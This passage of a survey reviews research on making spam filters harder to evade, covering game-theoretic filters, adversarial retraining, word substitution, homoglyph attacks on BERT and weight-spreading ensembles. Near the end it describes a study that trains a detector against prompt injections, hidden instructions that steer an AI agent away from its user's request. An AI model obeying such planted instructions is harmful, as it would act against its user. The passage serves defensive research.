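where Ẋ is the full set of altered messages. If several replies are equally good for the senders, the owner plans for the one that is worst for the filter. Two-level problems are hard to solve. Even if every cost and constraint is linear, they are NP-hard, a class of difficulty that also includes the knapsack problem.

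Brückner and Scheffer found a shortcut for the case in which senders can change every feature by any amount. The best reply then moves each message in a direction set by the filter's weights:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ w

where τᵢ is negative and its size depends on the price of alteration and on how much the sender gains from a slightly lower score. One equation per message replaces the whole lower level. A standard solver can then find a filter that no small adjustment would improve, though a very different filter might still be better.

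The reply is simplest when the spammer's loss is the score itself. With equally weighted messages, τᵢ is then −1/ρ_S. If ρ_S is 4 in the toy filter, the spammer changes the message "pills", "free" by subtracting a quarter of each word's weight from that word's amount. The amount of "pills" falls from 1 to 0.25 and "free" from 1 to 0.5, while "meeting" rises from 0 to 0.375 and "attached" from 0 to 0.3. The score drops from 5 to 0.83, below the threshold of 2.5.

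An owner who anticipates this can halve all the weights and the threshold. The plain message now scores 2.5 against a threshold of 1.25. A change of a given size now lowers the score by half as much, so the spammer also makes changes half as large. The score falls by only 1.04, to 1.46, and the filter blocks the message.

The example also exposes two weaknesses. First, it allows an email to contain three eighths of the word "meeting", which is impossible in practice. Second, halving the weights and the threshold together changes no verdicts, so a spammer who cares only about delivery would evade both filters in the same way. The protection in this case comes entirely from the assumption that spammers work harder when scores are larger. The logistic loss also depends on the size of the score, so it shares some of this problem.

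Brückner and Scheffer tried three versions of the sender's loss: the score, the logistic loss, and the exact opposite of the filter's loss. The third is the worst-case model, and their shortcut doesn't apply to it.

### Tests on later mail

Both papers used the same four collections, sorted by date:

- 169,612 emails from a service provider, collected from 2007 to 2010
- 128,117 from public mailing lists, with spam from the same years (1999 to 2006)
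- 108,178 private emails and newsletters, from 2005 to 2010
- 75,496 from a public spam-filtering benchmark, covering a few months of 2007

In the 2011 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer set aside the 4,000 oldest emails in each collection and trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from them, repeating this 20 times with different draws. They then divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and compared the filters on each, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. They scored the filters by F-measure, a kind of average of precision and the share of spam caught. The 2012 tests followed much the same plan.

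The ordinary filters included logistic regression and the support vector machine, a linear filter trained to keep spam and legitimate mail as far apart as possible. The table shows the number of blocks in which one method did significantly better than the other.

| Paper | Method | Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Nash logistic regression | logistic regression | 59 | 5 |
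| 2012 | Nash support vector machine | support vector machine | 65 | 2 |
| 2011 | Nash logistic regression | logistic regression | 72 | 0 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, logistic loss | logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, score as loss | logistic regression | 48 | 6 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, worst case | logistic regression | 29 | 0 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, logistic loss | Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |
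| 2011 | Stackelberg, worst case | Nash logistic regression | 2 | 57 |

Planning for a reply helped in most blocks. Whether the two sides were modeled as moving at once or in turn made little difference, but assumptions about the spammer's aims mattered much more. The worst-case filter improved on logistic regression but did worse than the Nash filter in 57 blocks, which supports the argument that a zero-sum opponent is too pessimistic a model of a spammer.

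These are some of the better tests of a preemptive defense because the later spam came from real spammers rather than the defender's own model. But those spammers were responding to the filters in use at the time, and none had studied the Nash or Stackelberg filters. Legitimate mail also changes over the years as topics and correspondents change, so the tests cannot separate the benefit of anticipating spammers from that of coping with ordinary change. The methods did about equally well on the benchmark that covered only a few months.

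The win counts also don't show how large the gains were, and both papers report the F-measures on later mail only as curves. The F-measure gives no extra weight to blocked legitimate mail. The model's cost factors could add that weight, but Brückner and colleagues had no data on costs and weighted all messages equally.

### If the model of the spammer is wrong

In their 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much a filter gains by planning for an attack, and how much it loses when that attack never comes. The filter's owner trained it on 400 messages, and a simulated spammer used another 400 to compute its equilibrium disguises. The researchers tested the filters on both the original and the altered messages and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

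| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary | Unaltered mail: Nash | Altered mail: ordinary | Altered mail: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Benchmark | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Figures are F-measures for logistic regression unless noted. The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection, by 0.006 to 0.018. But on the provider's unaltered mail it lost 0.033, more than twice what it gained under attack. Hardening therefore raises the provider's average F-measure only if spammers use the equilibrium disguises more than about 70% of the time. For the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%. The Nash support vector machine lost less on the provider's unaltered mail, 0.016, and gained 0.011 on altered mail.

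The loss in this test was modest because a spammer who does nothing departs only mildly from the model. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the owner plays a Nash equilibrium and the spammer does not, both may do arbitrarily badly. They advise against relying on the Nash filter if the spammer is irrational, if there may be several equilibria, or if the spammer can learn about the filter by probing it. The Stackelberg filter does not require a unique equilibrium or an uninformed spammer, but it still requires the spammer to minimize the cost function the owner wrote down.

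The owner is unlikely to get that cost function right. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_S, the spammer's penalty for altering a message, by training on older mail and testing different values on slightly newer mail. The value made almost no difference to results on the newer mail but had a much stronger effect on mail that came later. They concluded that ρ_S is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the spammer. For the remaining experiments they fixed it at 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine, values that had generally worked best on the newer mail. The owner's penalty, ρ_F, was easier to set, and values chosen by the same method came close to the best ones.

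The Nash filters did well on later mail even with these rough guesses, so they don't need an exact value. But the experiments varied only the weight within a single form of cost function, which penalizes the spammer by the squared size of a change. That form doesn't fit a spammer for whom disguising one word ruins the sales pitch but adding a hundred words does no harm.

### Choosing features that will last

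Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, also used a prediction game, but to assess before building a filter whether its features would still be useful after spammers had adapted. This would help an owner decide whether to use features that take continuous work to maintain, such as lists of trusted and blocked addresses.

In their game the spammer leads, choosing the alteration that will be most profitable after the owner has seen the altered spam and retrained the filter. Liu and Chawla also made the spammer the leader, in a zero-sum game. Brückner and Scheffer object that in this order spammers reveal their future mail before the owner chooses a filter, so the owner faces an ordinary training problem. The order does fit a filter that its owner retunes after each change in the spam. It is a model of reactive defense,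 and its preemptive use is to forecast where the cycle of alteration and retraining will end.

A shorter paper by the same three researchers, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, tests the idea on simulated data with six numerical features. An undetected item is worth 1 to the adversary, minus a penalty that grows with the amount of disguise. When both kinds of error were equally bad for the filter's owner, the adversary earned an average of 0.19 per item without disguise. With disguise and no penalty, the average rose to 0.50. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change, the best disguise the search found earned only 0.20, so disguise was hardly worthwhile.

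The adversary's payoff also depended on how much the owner wanted to avoid false positives. When blocking a good item was weighted ten times as heavily as missing a bad one, the payoff was 0.61 without any disguise and 0.98 when disguise carried no penalty.

Kantarcioglu and colleagues conclude that features that are expensive for spammers to change should be more useful in the long run than the words of a message. They point to 2005, when checks on senders' IP addresses and blocks on mail sent directly from home computers reduced the share of spam. The longer paper adds simulations in which a feature that works well at first may not stay effective. These results give a sensible reason to prefer some features over others, but they are not evidence about any particular spam filter, because the simulations use artificial distributions and the longer paper's case study is about online loan applications.

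### How large a game can be solved?

Brückner and colleagues trained their filters on 400 emails in most experiments and never on more than 3,200. The provider's mail contained 541,713 different terms, but they re-expressed each message as one number per training email, so a filter trained on 400 messages had only 400 weights. Solving the simultaneous game means finding these weights and all 400 altered messages, each also 400 numbers long, which makes 160,400 numbers. With 3,200 training emails the total is over 10 million, and with the 500,000 messages Lowd and Meek used it would be about 250 billion. The Stackelberg shortcut requires only one weight and one value of τ per training email, or 800 numbers for 400 emails.

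Training a Nash filter took up to 150 times as long as training its ordinary counterpart. The Stackelberg filter trained much faster than the other game-based filters when the sender's loss was the score itself. With the usual support vector machine loss, this version becomes a known one-player method that requires a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

In both papers, the advantage over ordinary filters was largest with few training messages and shrank as the number grew. The approach is therefore most attractive for a new or personal filter. A large provider with plenty of recent labelled mail would probably benefit least, and it would also need the most computing time.

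The problem of fractional words remains at any size. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are restrictive for features that are either present or absent. They expect that allowing values in between typically makes a filter too cautious, though less so than a worst-case filter.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, instead kept each word as either present or absent and solved the two-level problem exactly for linear filters. Their basic formulation was too slow to be practical, so they grouped spammers with similar aims and added constraints only as the solution required them. They report that the resulting filters significantly outperformed several earlier methods and were robust to errors in the model of the adversary. They also tried repeatedly attacking a filter and retraining it on the results, which worked nearly as well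 and scaled much better.

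## Does training on simulated attacks make a filter harder to evade?

Brückner and Scheffer could solve their game only by restricting what the spammer wants and how the spammer can alter a message. Adversarial training needs fewer assumptions. The owner trains a filter, generates altered versions of known spam that get past it, adds them to the training mail labeled as spam, and trains the filter again. The owner repeats these steps until the simulation produces no new versions that get past the filter.

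Suppose the owner of the toy filter simulates a spammer who has a budget of 3 units of effort and a message consisting of the words "pills" and "free". As before, inserting a word takes 1 unit and disguising one takes 3. In the first round, the simulated spammer gets through by inserting "meeting" and "attached". The owner adds the padded message to the training mail as spam. Suppose retraining shrinks the weights of the two good words to -0.7 each, which is enough to block the message. In the next round, the simulated spammer disguises "pills" as "p1lls", which has no weight, so the message scores 2 and gets through. Retraining gives "p1lls" a weight of +3. After that, no change within the budget gets the message through, and the loop ends.

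The finished filter blocks every attack in the simulation, but it still delivers a message with "pi11s", because the simulation contained only one misspelling. It also fails against a spammer willing to make changes totaling 4 units, since disguising "free" and inserting "meeting" gives a score of 3 - 0.7 = 2.3.

### What the loop tries to minimize

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, put this loop into a general form that works with any training method and any attack a program can simulate. Ideally, the owner would choose the weights w that

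minimize Σ loss(x, legitimate) + Σ loss(O(w, x), spam) + α‖w‖

The first sum covers the legitimate training mail, the second covers the spam, and the last term penalizes large weights. O(w, x) is the message a spammer would send in place of x if the filter had weights w. If the spammer simply wants to do as much damage as possible within a budget B, this becomes the min-max objective of adversarial training:

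min over w: Σ loss(x, legitimate) + Σ max loss(x′, spam) + α‖w‖

where the maximum is over every altered message x′ that costs at most B to make from x. Li and colleagues mostly assume a less destructive spammer, who minimizes the filter's score plus the cost of the changes. This makes the objective a two-level problem of the kind Brückner and Scheffer studied.

The objective is hard to minimize directly because any change in the filter's weights can change the spammer's best disguise. The loop therefore alternates between two easier steps, training the filter on a fixed set of disguises and then searching for new disguises with the filter fixed. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it finished in 5 to 20 rounds.

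The original spam stays in the training mail throughout. Retraining therefore avoids the problem that Dalvi and colleagues' filter had with plain spam.

### What the guarantee covers

When the loop ends, the training mail already contains the best disguise for every spam message against the final filter. The training loss includes the loss on that disguise, as well as the losses on the original message and on disguises from earlier rounds. Because none of these losses can be negative, the final filter's loss under attack cannot exceed its training loss. Li and colleagues state the result slightly differently, as an upper bound on the lowest loss under attack that any filter of the same type could achieve.

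The bound can be loose because it counts every disguise the loop has ever added, including many that no longer work. But Li and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the owner discards old disguises or gives them less weight to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

The guarantee also requires the simulation to find the spammer's best disguise, which is NP-hard in many attack models. If real spammers find better disguises than the simulation does, the bound does not apply to them. Li and colleagues use a search that picks a word at random, makes whichever change to it helps the spammer most, and repeats until further changes barely help. If the filter still blocks the result, the simulated spammer sends the original message. The search can get stuck on a mediocre disguise, so they run it from several starting points. They prove a weaker bound for this case,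 which holds with high probability and adds a margin for the disguises the search misses. In their tests, a few restarts were enough to make such misses rare.

Even with a perfect search, the bound applies only to the training mail, not to future mail, and only to the spammer described by O.

### Solving the problem exactly

Li and Vorobeychik also developed the exact method for linear filters that the loop approximates. It represents each spammer's choice by a set of yes-or-no variables. The variable z(a, i) is 1 if spammer i sends message a, and 0 otherwise. For a spammer who wants the least costly message that gets through, the main constraints are

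Σ z(a, i) = 1, summed over all messages a

Σ z(a, i) · cost(a, i) ≤ cost(a′, i) + M · (1 − r(a′)), for every message a′

where r(a′) is 1 if the filter delivers a′ and M is a very large number. The first line makes each spammer choose one message. The second prevents the spammer from choosing a message that costs more than some other message the filter would deliver. If the filter blocks a′, the large M makes the constraint irrelevant. A spammer whose choice exceeds the budget sends the original instead. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine yes-or-no variables with ordinary numbers, can then choose the weights and the spammers' replies together.

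With only 30 words, there are over a billion possible messages, so the program can't list them all. It starts with a random selection, finds the best filter for those, computes the spammers' best replies to that filter, adds them to the selection, and solves the problem again. It also replaces the individual spammers with 100 averaged ones. These shortcuts make the method less exact than its formulation, and Li and Vorobeychik described the result of an earlier version as only locally optimal.

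The exact method and the retraining loop both collect attacks round by round. In the exact method, each spammer chooses again from the whole list whenever the weights change, so an attack that no longer benefits the spammer does not affect the filter. The loop instead keeps training on every old attack.

Li and colleagues tested filters on Enron email, using only 30 words as features. The retrained filter was nearly as good as the exact one and much faster to compute, while an ordinary support vector machine was much easier to evade. The exact method can handle at most a few dozen words, and a filter that small could not represent Lowd and Meek's attacks, which added more than a hundred.

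The exact method outperformed earlier methods, including Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters. The simulated spammer in that test had a fixed budget for changing words. The exact method was designed for this kind of attacker, unlike the Stackelberg filters, so part of its advantage came from an attacker model that matched the test.

### Words with substitutes

Builders often reduce a filter's vocabulary to speed up training and to keep the filter from learning chance patterns in its training mail. For example, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cut more than 20,000 features to 500 in its spam experiment without significantly reducing accuracy. That test used mail that nobody had altered in response to the smaller vocabulary.

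*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed why this can be dangerous. Spammers can replace a telltale word with one that serves the same purpose, such as "cash" for "money", or change a couple of letters. If the builder has kept "money" and dropped "cash" because the two carried much the same information, the replacement removes the evidence completely. In the toy filter, changing "pills" to "tablets" lowers the score by 3 points and loses the spammer almost no sales.

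Earlier attacker models treated replacing a word with an equivalent as deleting that word and adding an unrelated one. Li and Vorobeychik instead grouped equivalent words into classes and counted a swap within a class as a much smaller change. This allows far more attacks within a given limit on total change.

They measured the effect on two email collections. For Enron, they trained filters on 3,172 messages and tested them on 2,000, half of them spam, in each of five rounds of cross-validation. They chose between 5 and 1,000 words from a pool of 3,000, keeping the words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. For Ling-Spam, they trained on 1,158 messages, tested on 289, and used between 5 and 500 words. They attacked naive Bayes filters, two types of support vector machine, and neural networks.

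On the Enron emails, the vocabulary size that gave the lowest error on ordinary mail was too small once spammers adapted. Filters with larger vocabularies did better under attack, despite the risk of overfitting. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors. Letting spammers replace words with equivalents could raise the error further, and the increase was greater when each word had more equivalents.

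Li and Vorobeychik's simple remedy was to give each class of equivalent words a single feature, which is present if any member of the class appears in the message. The toy filter would then treat "pills", "tablets" and "p1lls" as the same word. They report that this made filters significantly harder to evade. However, a filter with shared features can't weigh the members of a class differently, as Graham's did when it treated "V1agra" as stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra". The builder also has to list the equivalents in advance, so a spammer can still use a substitute that isn't on the list.

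The exact method instead chooses the vocabulary while allowing for the attack, using a penalty that sets many word weights to zero. It can therefore keep a word that helps little on ordinary mail if dropping it would give spammers an easy substitute.

### How well retraining worked on email

Because the loop uses ordinary training methods, Li and colleagues could run it on Enron mail with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They retrained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers, and varied how steeply the simulated spammer's penalty rose with the size of the changes. When the penalty was small, the ordinary filters did badly, especially the linear ones. The retrained filters kept high accuracy, precision and recall (the share of spam caught) at almost every penalty level. To test whether retraining lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, Li and colleagues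 used images of handwritten digits instead of email. The retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones, and were sometimes better.

The result for digits may not carry over to email. Brückner and colleagues' Nash filters did worse than ordinary ones on a provider's unaltered mail. Li and colleagues judged the two classes in the digit data far easier to separate than those in the Enron mail. They report the email results as curves and do not fix the false positive rate, so a provider can't tell from the experiments how much legitimate mail the hardened filter would block at its usual threshold.

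They also tested filters trained against a simulated spammer with the wrong costs. In one test, the defender assumed that costs grow exponentially with the size of a change, while the attacking spammer's costs grew with its square. In another, the defender did not account for the spammer's ability to swap equivalent words at low cost. The retrained filters still performed well in both. This is evidence that the defender does not need an exact cost function, but both spammers could change only the 2,000 features that the filter had trained on, so neither could use a new spelling outside that vocabulary.

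Ke and colleagues had participants alter 10 spam and phishing emails to evade a filter, then built a statistical model of how they did it. Li and colleagues later used this model as the simulated attacker in retraining, as well as testing the retrained filter on the messages the participants had written. It caught more of them than an ordinary filter did. The participants were also much less effective than the automated attacks, which suggests that simulations of an ideal spammer can overstate the danger. But ten emails are a small sample, and the participants were not trying to evade the retrained filter.

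### Ten batches and a growing budget

In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, a master's thesis at the University of Oregon, Bhuthegowda (2018) let a simulated spammer attack each new version of the filter. The experiment used 15,270 legitimate messages from Enron and 15,270 spam messages from an archive covering 2000 to 2016, mixed across the years and divided into ten equal batches.

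Bhuthegowda trained a logistic regression filter on one batch of mail. The spammer, who knew all the filter's weights, then altered the spam in the next batch, and Bhuthegowda tested the filter on the result. The altered batch could then join the training mail for the next filter, and so on through nine filters. Each change to a word used a random 1 to 3 units of the spammer's budget, which was 10, 15 or 20 units per message. With 10 units, the spammer could remove between 3 and 10 words, starting with those that lowered the score most per unit. Bhuthegowda adjusted the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 3% or 5% and averaged the results over 500 repetitions with different datasets.

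The table compares five ways of choosing the training mail.

| Training mail | When the spammer removed words | When the spammer added words |
|---|---|---|
| all attacked batches so far | best at every budget | among the best |
| all attacked and original batches so far | close to the best | among the best |
| all original batches so far | declined gradually | among the best |
| latest attacked batch only | poor at a budget of 10, better at 20 | poor |
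| latest original batch only | poor throughout | poor |

Every filter, including the hardened ones, did worse as the budget grew. Training on all the attacked batches gave a clear advantage when the attack removed words. When the attack added words, this training did about as well as training on the same number of original batches, even at a budget of 100, so the improvement there came from having more training mail rather than from the simulated attacks.

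This is a stricter test than attacking an old filter and training on the results, because each attack used the weights of the filter it targeted. But the spammer always used the same method, so the filters were never tested on a kind of attack missing from their training. Because the costs were random, the word carrying the sales pitch could also be among the easiest to remove. Bhuthegowda describes the results as impressive for synthetic data but doubts that they would hold if the spammer lacked complete knowledge of the filter. In that case, training on both original and attacked mail might work well.

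The choice of mail is another problem. A filter trained on all the years treated the names "dave" and "daren" as strong signs of legitimate mail, and most of its strongest signs of spam were character encodings, which computers use to store text. Bhuthegowda suggests that the encodings may stand out only because the Enron messages are much older than most of the spam. The simulated spammer may therefore have used part of its budget to remove differences between the two archives instead of disguising the spam's sales pitch.

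### Filters that read words in context

Many recent text filters use transformers, such as the widely used BERT. These neural networks interpret each word or piece of a word based on the text around it. They do not have one fixed weight per word, so an attacker cannot find the best disguise by sorting a list of weights.

Additional ordinary training does not reliably protect these filters, and it can make them easier to evade even as they become more accurate on ordinary spam. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) compared BERT and GPT-2 filters after one and two passes through the training data. In one set of tests, the second pass reduced the share of unaltered spam that BERT missed from 3.51% to 1.21%. But when the attacker inserted a chosen word at one point in the message, the attack's success rate rose from 5.11% to 13.08%, though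 it fell at some other points.

Training on simulated attacks can help, but a gain against one attack does not necessarily carry over to another. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which adversarial training raised the F-measure of a BERT phishing filter from 86.2% to 91.7%. It also cites an experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on messages written by ChatGPT. Those messages had perfect grammar, so training a filter on misspelled words would have helped little against them.

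Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested this more directly, on text messages instead of email. They used 67,010 messages and set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate ones for testing. Some of their simulated attacks changed a single character in a common spam word or replaced the word with a similar one. Others used invisible characters, or homoglyphs, which are letters from another alphabet that look the same as the originals but have different computer codes. The researchers sent samples between real phones to check that these characters survived delivery.

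| Messages | Accuracy of BERT before hardening |
|---|---|
| ordinary mix of spam and legitimate messages | 99.33% |
| unaltered spam used for the attacks | 99.0% |
| spam with a letter inserted in a word | 96.9% |
| spam with visibly similar characters, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% |
| spam with a space inserted in a word | 94.1% |
| spam with homoglyphs | 41.3% |

Even without hardening, BERT performed well against most visible changes, while three bag-of-words filters fell below 20% under every attack. After adversarial training, BERT's accuracy on ordinary messages was 98.93%, which would mean about 40 more mistakes per 10,000 messages than before the training.

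Salman and colleagues then hardened filters on some attacks and tested them on others. The protection was strong against the attacks used in training and carried over almost completely to others of the same class, but it left a substantial gap against homoglyphs. This fits how the attacks work. Training on inserted letters exposes a filter to many slightly damaged words, which prepares it for swapped letters but not for characters with entirely different codes. Another option is to convert homoglyphs back to ordinary letters before the filter processes them.

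The test may make the hardened filters look somewhat better than they are. Salman and colleagues disguised copies of a tenth of the spam in the test set and added them to the training data, so the filters had already trained on versions of some test messages. They also describe only one round of attack and retraining. Li and Vorobeychik argue that one round gives little protection, because the spammer can then attack the retrained filter. Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not enough and recommend combining it with several different filters.

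### Paraphrases and shifted embeddings

A spammer can also reword a whole message without misspelling anything. To simulate this, the filter's owner needs a program that rewords messages without changing their meaning. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. Prompt injections differ from spam, but an attacker can likewise phrase the same instruction in many ways.

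One method uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious sentences. The other changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text inside the detector. It shifts each embedding slightly in the direction that makes the detector most likely to miss the sentence. A computer can find such a shift quickly, but there may be no real sentence with the resulting numbers, just as no real email could contain the three eighths of the word "meeting" that the toy spammer used.

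Liu and colleagues train the detector to minimize

α · (loss on attacked texts) + (1 − α) · (loss on original texts)

At α = 0 this is ordinary training, and higher values give the attacks more influence. In Li and colleagues' loop, that influence grows with every round. Setting α by hand lets the owner choose how much ordinary performance to sacrifice, but the loop's guarantee does not cover such reweighting.

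Both methods often made the detector considerably harder to evade than ordinary training did, but they also made the agent moderately less useful. Training on paraphrases tended to work somewhat better than training on shifted embeddings. The language model's paraphrases were not designed to evade the detector, whereas some of the test attacks were worded to get past the specific defense in place. Training on a weak version of an attack therefore gave some protection against a stronger version.

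Liu and colleagues chose not to train their detector on the adaptive attacks used in their tests, because they expected it would fit those attacks too closely and fail against others. The downside of hardening also varied between applications such as banking and travel, so they suggest tuning the detector separately for each one.

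## Can a filter avoid depending on a few telling words?

A bag-of-words filter hardened on one misspelling can still miss the next. But if the filter has no weights for "p1lls", "pi11s" or "pills" with a Cyrillic letter, using any of them has the same effect as deleting "pills" from the message. The filter's owner can therefore prepare for missing words without predicting how spammers will disguise them.

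### Training for the worst missing words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a linear filter on the assumption that K features of any message may be missing when the filter classifies it. The owner chooses K but doesn't say which features will go. Training plans for the worst case, in which each message loses the K features that contribute most to the correct verdict. The weights w have to

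minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ max [1 − yᵢ w·x̃ᵢ]₊

where the maximum is over every version x̃ᵢ of training message xᵢ with K features set to zero. As before, yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and C sets how much errors matter compared with large weights. With K = 0, this is an ordinary support vector machine. Its loss is zero when a score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and it rises steadily as the score falls short of that.

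Suppose a message contains "pills", "free", "online" and "order", and the threshold is 2.5 as before. The table compares the original toy filter, which gives no weight to "online" and "order", with one that gives all four words the same weight.

| Weights | Full score | Best word missing | Best two missing | Best three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

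One disguised word gets the message past the first filter, but the spammer has to disguise three to get past the second. With K = 1, the worst-case loss on this message is 1.5 for the first filter and 0 for the second, so this message moves training toward the second. Other messages may move it the other way. For example, a shop's confirmation of an online order contains "online" and "order". It scores 0 with the first filter and 2.8 with the second, which blocks it.

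For a fixed filter, finding the worst deletion only requires sorting the words by their contribution. The difficulty is that the order changes as training changes the weights, which again makes this a two-level problem. Globerson and Roweis remove the lower level by rewriting the sum of the K largest contributions as a minimum:

minimize K·z + Σ vⱼ subject to z + vⱼ ≥ contribution of word j, and vⱼ ≥ 0

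For contributions of 3, 2, 0 and 0 and K = 1, the best choice is z = 3 with every vⱼ at zero, which gives 3. For K = 2, the best choice is z = 2 with v = 1 for "pills" and zero for the rest, which gives 2·2 + 1 = 5. Both levels are now minimizations, so a standard solver can solve them together and find the best weights, which Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg method could not guarantee.

The method adds one variable for every word in every training message. Globerson and Roweis consider it feasible for about a thousand messages and a thousand features. They also studied a milder adversary that removes the same K features from all messages at once, as might happen when a topic goes out of fashion. That version is harder to solve, because they know of no efficient alternative to trying every combination of K features. With 185 words and K = 10, there are about ten million billion combinations.

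The model fits spam imperfectly because its adversary also deletes good words from legitimate mail, which no spammer does, and never inserts words. These flaws may partly cancel out. A filter that has to recognize legitimate mail without the word "meeting" cannot give that word an extreme weight, so a spammer gains less by inserting it.

Globerson and Roweis first tried the method on artificial data with one strong feature and 19 weaker ones. As they deleted the strong feature more often, the ordinary support vector machine made more errors, while the hardened version's error rate stayed roughly constant. They then used two email collections, Spambase (57 features) and 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox (185 features). They trained on 50 messages, tested on 300, and deleted up to 50 features from the test mail. On Spambase, the hardened filter made fewer errors than the ordinary one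 even with nothing deleted. On the mailbox, it did better up to about 20 deletions. After that, both filters approached the 40% error rate of a filter that labels every message legitimate.

These tests are weaker than the theory because Globerson and Roweis deleted features at random, whereas a spammer would target the telling words, which is the case the filter is designed for. In the digit experiments on which the spam tests were modeled, they also chose K using held-out examples with the same number of deletions as the test set, so the defender knew how severe the damage would be. They suggest that the filter's advantage on unaltered mail may come from the ordinary filter overfitting its tiny training set. They plot only the overall error rate, which does not separate missed spam from blocked legitimate mail.

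### Spreading the weight

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, aim directly for even weights. They try to keep training from overemphasizing strong words and neglecting weak ones, because a spammer can often guess the most telling words. They accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered mail.

One method is to train several linear filters, each on a random subset of the words, and average their weights. A filter trained without "pills" has to rely more on "free", "online" and "order". The averaged filter takes no longer to score a message than a single one.

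Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, noticed that this closely resembles the random subspace method, a standard way of building ensembles (groups of classifiers that work together). They compared it with bagging, which gives each filter all the words but a different random sample of the training messages, drawn with replacement. Bagging may reduce a telling word's weight because some samples leave out the messages that made the word look telling.

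To measure evenness, they sort the weights by size, ignoring signs, and calculate the share F(k) of the total that belongs to the k largest. With n weights, evenness is

E = 2/(n − 1) · [n − Σ F(k)]

E ranges from 0, when one word has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal. For weights of 3, 2, 0 and 0, the cumulative shares are 0.6, 1, 1 and 1, so E is 0.27.

The experiments used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages from April to July of that year. The word filters used a 20,000-word vocabulary. They were trained on the first 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000. With this much data, Globerson and Roweis's method would need about 400 million extra variables.

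Biggio and colleagues also retrained SpamAssassin, a widely used filter. It adds up weights for several hundred yes-or-no tests, such as whether a header has a known fault. Its developers adjust the weights by hand because they don't consider the automatically learned ones reliable enough. The table gives the share of unaltered spam each filter caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. The ensembles have ten members, each trained on half the messages or half the features.

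| Filter | Method | Spam caught | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| words | single support vector machine | 99.3% | 0.233 |
| words | bagging | 99.7% | 0.263 |
| words | random feature subsets | 99.3% | 0.239 |
| SpamAssassin | single support vector machine | 98.3% | 0.147 |
| SpamAssassin | bagging | 98.5% | 0.154 |
| SpamAssassin | random feature subsets | 97.0% | 0.314 |
| SpamAssassin | weights set by the developers | 97.4% | 0.601 |

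Biggio and colleagues then simulated a spammer who knew the weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first, removing signs of spam and adding signs of legitimate mail. Bagging always made the word filters harder to evade. Random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly in ensembles of more than five members, but never helped the support vector machine. For SpamAssassin, bagging made little difference, while random subsets nearly always helped and sometimes matched or beat the developers' weights against strong attacks. A likely reason is that nine of SpamAssassin's tests, all linked to its built-in text classifier, are far more telling than the rest, and random subsets leave some members of the ensemble without most of those tests.

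The improvement for word filters was small in absolute terms. A spammer who knew the weights could reduce average detection to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message, whether the filter was a single logistic regression or an ensemble of them. The same reduction took more than 60 changes when the spammer's ranking of the words was partly scrambled, and more than 400 when the ranking was random. Keeping the weights secret therefore protected the filter much more than spreading them more evenly across words.

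Averaged linear filters amount to one linear filter with one list of weights, so they are not covered by some researchers' argument that ensembles are safer because an attacker has to fool several classifiers. Choosing at random which filter handles each message is a separate defense. Biggio and colleagues also cite earlier work on identity checks that combine several biometric traits, where faking one trait was enough to pass.

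The SpamAssassin results call for some caution because the simulation changed the outcomes of the filter's tests directly, without using actual emails. Some combinations of outcomes may be impossible for any email to produce.

### Why an even filter can still be easy to evade

Biggio and colleagues found that filters with more even weights were mostly harder to evade. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* by training 200 linear filters on 200 emails each. They found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the average number of words a spammer would have to change to evade it.

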